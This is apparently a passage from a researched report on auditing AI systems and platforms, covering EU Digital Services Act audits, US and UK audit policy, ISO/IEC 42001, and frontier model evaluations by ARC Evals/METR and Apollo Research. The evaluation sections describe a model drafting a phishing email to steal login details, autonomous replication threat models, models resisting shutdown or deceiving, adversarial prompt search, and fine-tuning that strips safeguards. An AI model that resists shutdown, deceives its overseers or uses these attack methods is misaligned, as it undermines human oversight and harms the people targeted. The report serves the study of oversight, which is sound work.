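| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

(An earlier count by three of the firm's staff, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), gave 18 negative opinions in the first round. They apparently included the two services without an overall opinion.)

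The overall opinion carries little information. If an auditor checked 60 obligations and a company had an independent 94% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 60 would be about 2% (0.94^60). A careful company would therefore nearly always receive the same overall opinion as a careless one. The conclusions on single obligations are more useful. In the second round, for example, 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to notify people of decisions about content they had reported.

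These conclusions are also hard to compare across companies. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. But its auditor judged whole articles of the law in the second round, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article, which may have exaggerated the change. X, formerly Twitter, received no negative conclusion on any obligation in the second round, yet its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

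Two services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025. Some third-round reports were still missing on December 1, 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the available ones. It gave no count of audit opinions but reported that Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

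### Whose criteria?

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They brought habits from financial auditing, where auditors can rely on detailed accounting standards. The DSA is less specific. For example, it requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content but does not define "frequently".

Holznagel expected auditors to interpret such words, but in its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook had in effect helped to write the criteria for its own audit. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook applied this rule, but it did not say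 whether the rule was strict enough.

The auditors have a partial defence, because the delegated regulation requires them to draw up criteria using information from the company, including its benchmarks. Similar platforms might also get different verdicts if each auditor interpreted the law independently. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective but considers this an advantage, because competing interpretations would help to clarify a new law. His argument is persuasive, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether a company complies with the DSA. An auditor who adopts the company's reading of the law checks only whether the company meets its own interpretation, which is an easier test. The published definitions are still useful because regulators and the public can now dispute them.

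The audits of systemic risk also dealt mostly with procedure. A platform has to assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that at least three auditors found the policies for this unclear. The auditors recommended clearer policies and staff training, but did not say whether any particular launch should have led to an assessment.

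Direct tests of risk would be harder. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 37% chance of containing none. Someone with legal training also has to judge each doubtful case. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) compares sampling methods for such tests. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines all 19 reports from the first round and finds significant weaknesses even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

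Auditors scrutinized algorithms the least, although algorithms cause many of the risks the law addresses. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the recommendation system's documentation and code and confirmed that the main factors matched YouTube's public description, but stated that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. A researcher with a few hundred sock puppet accounts might learn more than EY did about which videos YouTube recommends to teenagers, despite knowing much less about its code.

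### Investigations and the choice of auditor

Auditors also declined to give conclusions on some provisions that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the core duties on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised its members to be cautious in such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The possibility that the Commission had other evidence hardly justifies giving no opinion, rather than a qualified one, on the obligations that worried regulators most.

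FTI, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the group's advice and reached negative conclusions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating. It found, among other failures, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected these risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation.

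Albert asks whether the episode amounts to audit capture. X had the right to change auditors, and some other EU laws require companies to do so regularly. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, 17 kept their auditors, and most of those 17 services had received a negative overall opinion. Pornhub received the same unwelcome finding from FTI twice. So auditors do not usually lose a client by giving a bad result. But the DSA lets a company replace an unusually critical auditor with one it can expect to be cautious, and auditors know this. Letting a regulator choose the auditor, as *Outsider Oversight* had proposed, would remove this pressure.

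An audit can also miss a risk if the company leaves it out of its own assessment. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that the resulting images included at least 23,000 of child sexual abuse. She found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok as a risk. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI features make sexual imagery cheaper to produce, but referred mostly to images made elsewhere.

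The Commission can act without waiting for an auditor. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. In October it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations, on condition that an independent auditor check the work, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti (2026). This audit is narrower than the annual one because the auditor can compare what Temu does with a specific plan the Commission has approved.

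On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web to answer users. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The audit will cover the service people use in Europe, while separate rules in the EU AI Act apply to the models behind it.

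## US inquiries and British strategies to build an audit market

The Digital Services Act required large platforms to hire auditors, and accounting firms were ready to do the work. Developers of most other AI systems had no such duty in the early 2020s. Those that still wanted an audit had few qualified auditors to choose from, and there was no accepted standard for the audits. The American and British governments both tried to change this, and each had to work out who could supply credible audits, what the auditors should check and who should pay.

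### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists the Blueprint's five principles in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data. People should also know when a system affects them and be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint mentioned independent audits but was not law, so a rejected job applicant could not sue an employer under it.

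NIST, the US standards agency, followed in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary procedure in four parts called govern, map, measure and manage. Following it, the vendor of a résumé screener would put named people in charge of the screener's risks, then describe who uses the software and whom it affects. The vendor would also test the screener, for example by comparing selection rates, and decide what to do about any problems. NIST recommends that people who did not build a system help assess it regularly, but these people can be the vendor's own staff.

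NIST's framework has no pass mark. It lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security and fairness, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Two vendors could follow every step and find the same adverse impact ratio of 0.7, and one could release its product while the other withheld it. An auditor could confirm that both had followed the procedure without learning whether either product was fair.

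### NTIA's inquiry

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and has no power to regulate AI companies. In April 2023 it opened a public inquiry into AI audits and similar checks, with 34 questions. It asked whether audits could achieve much without legal standards, whether financial auditing was a useful model, and whether trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements hindered auditors. In question 28, it asked what audits cost and which organisations should pay for them.

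Another question was what data auditors of hiring software could use. An employer that has just installed a custom-built tool has no past decisions for an auditor to analyse. If other employers already use the tool, the vendor may have data that the employer lacks. NTIA also noted a worry that overly narrow audits would give false assurance, as critics had said of the pymetrics audit.

The inquiry drew more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. NTIA's final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Ellen Goodman, principal author, 2024), attributes about 1,250 of them to individuals writing for themselves and 175 to organisations. Industry accounted for roughly 48% of the organisations, advocacy groups 37% and research institutions 15%.

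Commenters broadly agreed that companies should assess their own systems and that independent evaluators should examine some of them too, but they disagreed about whether the law should require independent audits. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* reports that commenters identified lack of access to AI systems as one of the main barriers.

Industry groups mostly opposed mandatory audits. TechNet, which represents technology companies, called them premature, and a human resources association objected that no mature standards existed for judging bias in hiring tools. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the law to require internal impact assessments instead.

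The Chamber's estimate was plausible. AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit took about 2,000 hours, even though the auditors did not test any models. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, it would have cost $300,000, which is a small sum for a drug company but could be prohibitive for a start-up with five employees. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system.

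Supporters of mandatory audits doubted that companies would choose rigorous ones. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, considered voluntary evaluations insufficient, and one commenter warned that any market pressure would probably favour lax audits. GovAI, a research institute, recommended that developers of foundation models commission outside audits of their models and governance before and after release. Three advocacy groups wanted to require companies to prove that their products were not harmful, rather than leave regulators and injured users to prove harm.

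Some commenters went further and proposed licences for the most capable models. OpenAI supported licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Engine, which represents start-ups, replied that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. OpenAI was already one of the leading developers, so it had its own interest in licensing.

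Commenters also disagreed about how to keep auditors independent. Some wanted to borrow the definition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial audits passed after Enron's collapse. Others answered that an auditor could meet any formal definition and still try to please the client who pays. Goodman also pointed out that strict rules on independence and qualifications could leave too few auditors. Looser rules would bring in more auditors, but their audits might be worth less.

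### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published eight recommendations in March 2024. The most important was that federal agencies should use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, gave systems that directly affect physical safety or health as examples, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). He compared the proposed audits to the financial audits of public companies.

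Goodman accepted that there were too few auditors and standards to require audits of every high-risk system immediately, and suggested delaying some requirements. But she argued that requiring audits would help the field mature. This is a good answer to TechNet, because firms have little reason to train auditors or refine their methods while few clients will pay for audits. The market may therefore never mature if the government waits for it to do so before requiring them.

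Goodman's view of what auditors should check combined the two approaches that later divided frontier auditors. She thought an audit should at least test a company's claims about its system. It should also apply outside criteria, regardless of those claims, on matters such as how the company reduces risks, the quality of its data and what it tells the public. She wanted the government to help create basic guidelines for what audits cover and how auditors conduct them, and suggested that auditors might need certification. Until common standards existed, auditors would have to publish their methods so that others could judge their work.

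NTIA did not fully answer its own question about who should pay for audits. Goodman recommended public money for test data, computing power and training, which would make audits cheaper. She also listed ways to reduce companies' costs, such as letting auditors ask a standard set of questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. She mentioned fees from AI companies as a possible source of funding but took no position on them. The report did not settle whether a company required to get an audit would choose and pay its own auditor.

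Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the whole approach in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster to new technology. NIST's voluntary framework is easier to revise than a statute, but companies can ignore it.

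### What the government adopted and replaced

While NTIA was considering the comments, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2023. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks. They also promised to invest in security, encourage outsiders to report flaws and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. Outside testing brought the commitments closer to an audit than NIST's framework was, but the testers had no guaranteed right to publish what they found.

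Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to hire an auditor. The order also told NIST to develop guidance on testing and auditing AI, and Goodman expected this work to supply some of the missing standards. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024.

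On March 28, 2024, a day after NTIA's report, the White House budget office issued rules for the government's own AI. Before using a system that could affect people's rights or safety, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and obtain an independent evaluation. The evaluators could work for the same agency if they had not helped to develop the system, so the evaluation could be a first-party audit. Agencies generally had until December 2024 to comply or stop using the system.

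President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order. In April the budget office replaced the 2024 rules with a new version for "high-impact" AI, which kept impact assessments, testing before use and a review by agency staff who had not built the system. The checks on government systems therefore survived better than the reporting duty on private developers.

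The Blueprint and the companies' commitments were not legally binding, so Trump had no legal requirements to revoke. NIST's framework remained available, though the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. By then, the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gave NIST's work some legal weight. For example, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

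### Britain's plan for an assurance industry

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which proposed an industry that would sell audits, certification and similar checks. The government expected this industry to be worth billions of pounds, according to Computing's *UK publishes roadmap to create an 'AI assurance ecosystem'*.

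NorwAI's *Regulation of AI in the United Kingdom* summarises the two problems that CDEI wanted this industry to solve. A hospital considering software that reads X-rays, for example, needs reliable evidence that the software works, which CDEI called an information problem. Someone also has to explain that evidence in terms a hospital manager can use, which CDEI called a communication problem. CDEI hoped Britain would have a thriving and effective system for doing both within five years, by December 2026.

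The plan had six areas for action, including generating demand for assurance and creating a competitive market, according to Digital Policy Alert. CDEI also wanted better links between companies and independent researchers. It worked with other departments on a pilot AI Standards Hub to increase Britain's role in writing international standards.

Britain's regulators then considered what such firms might sell. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, privacy, communications and financial services. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, distinguished three kinds of audit, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A governance audit checks whether an organisation followed the right policies. An empirical audit uses an algorithm's inputs or outputs to measure its effects, and a technical audit examines its code,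 data or methods.

The regulators cited ProPublica's COMPAS investigation as an example of an empirical audit, and also included "mystery shopper" tests, which resemble the housing tests of the 1970s. So they counted outside investigations as audits, which Lam and colleagues would not. But a market supplies few such investigations, because companies rarely pay someone to investigate them without their cooperation.

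The paper was meant for discussion and did not set policy. The regulators expected auditing to grow but saw a lack of specific rules and standards outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation, according to Reed Smith's *UK regulators publish two discussion papers on algorithmic systems*. DRCF (2022) reports that 31 organisations and individuals responded to the paper and its companion on the benefits and harms of algorithms. In *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023), the forum announced plans to look at the growing market for third-party audits.

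The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its first study of the assurance market in November 2024. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the market at 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, contributing £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT expected this contribution to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcame the barriers to using AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

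The roadmap also lists 161 UK-based assurance firms but does not explain how this number relates to the 524. Foreign companies with British customers might account for much of the difference. Neither figure shows how many companies carry out independent audits, because DSIT counts other services as assurance too and says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

DSIT acknowledged that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm. The report's concerns included software that applied the four-fifths rule outside American employment law, where the rule originated.

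### Certifying people, methods or firms

A customer who cannot judge an audit needs some other reason to trust the auditor. DSIT considered three ways to provide one, which it called professionalisation, process certification and accreditation.

| Route | What someone would check | Why DSIT chose or postponed it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Whether an individual auditor has the right skills | Chosen for the near term, though it depends on good training courses |
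| Process certification | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, meets a technical standard | Postponed because the standards are new and firms' services vary widely |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm can do the work competently and impartially | Postponed because few suitable standards exist and firms offer very different services |

Professional certification typically requires someone to take a course and show that they have learned the material. For registration, an authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as it does for dentists. DSIT thought it was too early to create a regulated profession, so it planned to develop a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills first. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing was relatively mature.

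The other routes depend more heavily on technical standards. If DSIT had certified methods for bias audits in 2025, the certification might have implied a consensus that did not exist and made the methods harder to improve. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Companies seeking approval for security products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria typically waited six months to a year, and many gave up because of the cost. Small audit firms could face the same delays and costs.

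These were sensible reasons to start with people, but a qualified auditor can still produce a poor audit if the client withholds the training data. DSIT acknowledged that auditors often lacked access to information and planned to list what each type of audit requires, which could lead to guidelines for clients. Until clients have some obligation to follow such guidelines, an auditor whose client is reluctant to share information can only narrow the audit or turn down the work.

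Research by the Alan Turing Institute for DSIT found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical performance. Those who examine an organisation's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test models need more technical knowledge. Audit firms mostly trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

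DSIT also announced £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due to open in spring 2026. An earlier competition had given four teams more than £500,000 in total to develop ways to audit systems for bias, including in recruitment and financial services.

By June 2026 the government had a consortium in place to build the profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes its members' roles. BCS, a professional body for people in computing, leads on professional standards. The National Physical Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute lead on measurement and new methods, while techUK, a trade association, leads an industry advisory group. BCS had campaigned for registration, and in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* it welcomed the plan as reflecting its members' recommendations. BCS has an interest in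 the outcome because it already certifies professionals.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

While the consortium worked on skills, a more limited form of certification was already available. In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Because organisations anywhere can apply the same requirements, the standard gave the market its first widely shared criteria for an AI audit.

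To qualify, the vendor of a résumé screener would have to define which of its activities the certificate should cover, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI and the screener's possible effects on applicants and society. It would compare its safeguards with the standard's list of 38 and justify leaving any out. It would also have to check its own system through internal audits and management reviews, and correct the faults it found.

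An outside certification body usually audits the vendor in two stages. Its auditors first review the documents, then look for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies. It adds AI-specific rules to an older, general standard for certifying management systems, including rules on auditors' knowledge of AI and how much time an audit should take. An accreditation body such as UKAS can use it to check a certification body, which in turn checks the vendor. This makes it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates that look the same as those from qualified firms.

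The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was still developing accreditation for certifying AI management systems when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its roadmap in September 2025. DSIT described this as the most feasible near-term way to use accreditation to improve audit firms. The pilot covered only that one type of service, so a customer could not use it to judge whether the same firm was competent to test a model for bias.

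The certificate has a similar limit, because the auditor examines how the vendor makes decisions about its software but does not necessarily test the software. The vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the standard's requirements. A vendor that finds an adverse impact ratio of 0.6, records the problem and accepts the risk under those criteria might still qualify. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but that does not show whether its models are safe.

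ISO/IEC 42001 improves on a general promise to use AI responsibly because an auditor can refuse a certificate to a company that has no procedure for assessing harm, or has one that nobody follows. It is also more useful to auditors than NIST's framework because its requirements are mandatory for anyone who wants certification. But ISO sells its standards, so a job applicant who wants to know what the certificate means may have to pay to read the requirements.

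### Recommendations without a law, a market without a duty

The American inquiry produced a stronger answer to the problem of demand for audits. NTIA concluded that market incentives were not enough and that government should require audits of some high-risk systems. But it could only recommend this requirement, along with national registries of audits and high-risk systems, and needed other agencies or Congress to act. The Biden administration left office ten months after the report, and the change of president undid much of its programme because little of it was in statute. By September 2026 the White House had returned to voluntary promises, including one to use outside auditors, in an accord with six technology companies.

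Britain's programme continued after the change of government in 2024, probably in part because both main parties could support an industry expected to create jobs and exports. It has also done more to specify the skills auditors need. Britain had no general law requiring companies to buy AI audits, and the 2025 roadmap did not propose one. Fifteen months before CDEI's five-year target date, DSIT still described the market as nascent and the quality of its services as unclear.

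techUK, which represents technology companies, reports that demand also comes from investors, who ask for evidence of assurance before investing, from insurers, who consider it when deciding what to cover, and from buyers, who have begun to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures for how often this happens. An employer that refuses to buy a résumé screener without an independent audit may influence a vendor as much as a law would, though the employer may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about applicants whom the software wrongly rejects.

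A professional qualification also would not remove the auditor's financial dependence on the client. Raji and colleagues had hoped to reduce that dependence by paying auditors from a central fund, but DSIT's roadmap has no such fund for ordinary audits, and the £11 million is for developing new methods. A British company that wants an AI audit can still choose and pay its own auditor, and can switch to a more lenient one for the next audit.

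## Why frontier AI testing was called evaluation

When DSIT, a British government department, set out in 2025 to build a profession of AI auditors, it had already been testing the most capable AI models for more than a year. It tested them through the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's staff called their work evaluation. The American researchers who tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it also called their work evaluation, and later insisted that they had not audited the model.

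### The first outside tests

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation run by Paul Christiano, hired Beth Barnes and started a team, ARC Evals, to explore independent evaluations of the newest models, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. The team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and described the work in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). It left ARC later that year and became METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research.

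Some people thought METR was an auditor. In May 2024 Barnes posted a clarification that METR "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude", describing the tests as research collaborations or "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release.

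METR added that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, so even that term overstated its work. OpenAI had acknowledged the limited access when it released GPT-4. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and never had the final version, which was better at solving some problems.

### From bias tests to extreme risks

Machine learning researchers already measured models' gender bias, truthfulness and toxic language, and they called these measurements evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed "extending this toolbox" to risks such as a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

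They wanted two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down.

Shevlane and colleagues kept the word "audit". They defined an external model audit as an evaluation in which an independent outsider judges, or helps someone else judge, whether it is safe to release a model or train a new one. In discussing these audits, they cited ARC Evals' work alongside papers by Raji and Mökander, and they urged governments to make such audits mandatory. One co-author was Christiano, whose organisation had run the tests that METR later declined to call audits.

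Governments mostly adopted the language of evaluation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that AI poses significant risks, according to a later account by Britain's AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the task of testing emerging types of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would not be a regulator, designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Officials mentioned auditing as a neighbouring field whose best practices might help with security tests.

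Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It gave developers its feedback without any warranty of accuracy.

In the United States, President Biden had asked NIST for guidance on both testing and auditing. NIST's AI Safety Institute drafted advice for developers on preventing misuse of their models, and METR asked the institute to say more about how testers should draw out a model's full abilities. By then, Christiano had become the institute's head of AI safety.

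### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of how a model could cause serious harm. ARC Evals was worried about a model that could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and cope with whatever obstacles it met. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

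The evaluators then break the threat into tasks they can score, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. One task that METR demonstrated at Bletchley was to steal a volunteer student's login details. Given only that instruction, the model made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but it could not build a fake university website or finish setting up an email account to send the email from.

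In the next step, elicitation, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so they connect it to a program, called scaffolding, that gives it a goal, then repeatedly carries out the action it selects and reports the result. A person watches and can intervene. The testers also try different instructions and, if the developer allows it, fine-tune the model. ARC Evals found that the quality of the scaffolding and instructions significantly affected the results.

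Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its answers. Anyone who had tested the model earlier would have underestimated its abilities.

The score is usually the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times will see no successes about 60% of the time, but a criminal who tries 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. A score of zero therefore shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not get the model to complete the task.

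Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger protection or a halt. ARC Evals concluded that casual users were highly unlikely to get the versions it tested close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning them. Finally, the developer decides how to respond. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that if the results are worrying, it should delay training, change its methods, build a weaker model or restrict the release.

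The yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms show what the early tests lacked.

| | Platform audit under the Digital Services Act | ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Duties set out in law | Tasks and a threshold chosen by the testers |
| Access | The company must provide all relevant data | Early versions only, without fine-tuning |
| Result | An opinion on whether the company complied | An estimate of what the model could do |
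| Publication | Public, except for confidential passages | No right to disclose findings |
| Follow-up | The company must act on recommendations or justify refusing | No formal expectation |

The platform audits had the advantage of a legal right of access, but that right is of little use to an auditor who doesn't test the product. EY gave no opinion on how YouTube's recommendation algorithms worked, while ARC Evals' staff ran GPT-4 and observed what it did.

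### Why the testers avoided "audit"

The earliest reason was probably habit, since researchers used to benchmarks already called testing a model "evaluation". ARC's team had "Evals" in its name before it had worked under a developer's restrictions, so the reasons METR gave in 2024 cannot explain the original choice. The team's first public report, which it called a "pilot study", described methods for giving early warning of dangerous models.

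The lack of standards is a good explanation for why the testers issued no verdicts. Casper and colleagues agreed with the British institute that standards were lacking, and wrote that no norms for AI audits were widely accepted as of January 2024. But other people had used the word "audit" despite the same lack. Sandvig and colleagues had proposed audits of online platforms without an agreed standard, and AstraZeneca had paid for an ethics-based audit that awarded no certificate.

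Standards are also harder to publish in this field because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The British institute keeps its methods confidential for a similar reason. But outsiders who don't know the methods cannot tell what a good result means, so the result is a poor basis for an audit opinion.

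METR's own explanation for the term was that its access was voluntary and limited. This deserves weight because METR knew what the companies had allowed. But the explanation assumes that auditing is closer to financial auditing than to civil rights testing, in which auditors had neither permission nor inside access. Casper and colleagues disagreed with METR far more about the label than about the tests. They called outside tests of leading models audits, but complained that these audits were inadequate.

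There is little evidence that fear of legal liability led people to call the testing "evaluation". The British institute's refusal to give warranties suggests that its lawyers had thought about liability, but the same disclaimer would have worked for an audit. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers limit access partly because an auditor might expose poor risk management and leave them open to lawsuits, but that concern would apply whatever auditors called themselves.

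People moving between organisations helped to spread the vocabulary. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI when she helped write Shevlane and colleagues' paper, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, according to the institute. Yet she and Barnes already knew the term "audit", because both had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report with 59 authors that recommended a task force on third-party audits. This makes METR's explanation more believable, because Barnes had reason to distinguish her team's work from the audits she had helped to propose.

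The methods of the two fields also overlapped. In one of its early studies, the British institute invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model for career advice, changing details such as the parents' occupations. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. The institute called this an evaluation, though it was also a correspondence study, like the Emily-and-Lakisha experiment.

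### Apollo and Casper keep the word

In 2023, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, described its mission as auditing. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists model evaluation as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training design, release plans, security, and the governance of the institutions involved. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues similarly linked the two terms by treating evaluations as a source of evidence for audits.

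Apollo Research was describing what auditors should become, and acknowledged that they were still far from it. Auditors could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore. With only a handful of possible customers, an auditor would also be tempted to please them. Apollo therefore wanted regulators to choose the auditors and to be able to stop a release. It also feared that developers might use audits as "legal shields" after an accident, which would give them a reason to favor the word "audit".

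Three of Apollo's researchers also contributed to Casper and colleagues' argument against relying on black-box tests. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt alter the chance of a forbidden answer, and use a computer to search for the changes that raise it most. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be very unlikely to find them.

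Several experiments had shown that fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples could remove its safeguards almost entirely. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a chat window may therefore become dangerous if someone steals its weights, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity can also check whether a second program can predict from that activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no such program can, the model probably isn't adapting its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect, and the failure of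 one program would not prove that the information is missing.

Developers' main objection is that an auditor with the weights could leak them, which would expose the company's trade secrets and might give criminals a dangerous tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box access, and notes that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in use. Google went further in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that methods such as input/output testing would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

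They propose three ways to reduce the risk of a leak:

- **Remote access:** auditors run their tests on the developer's servers through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. They could first build the tests on a mock model.
- **Visits:** auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, an early version of the embedded evaluators of 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors.
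- **Legal duties:** auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them, as financial auditors do.

This is a strong answer to a blanket refusal, because developers already trust employees whom rivals regularly try to recruit. It is weaker on the details, because some calculations that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues admit that nobody had yet designed an interface both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

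### Searching a model for a hidden objective

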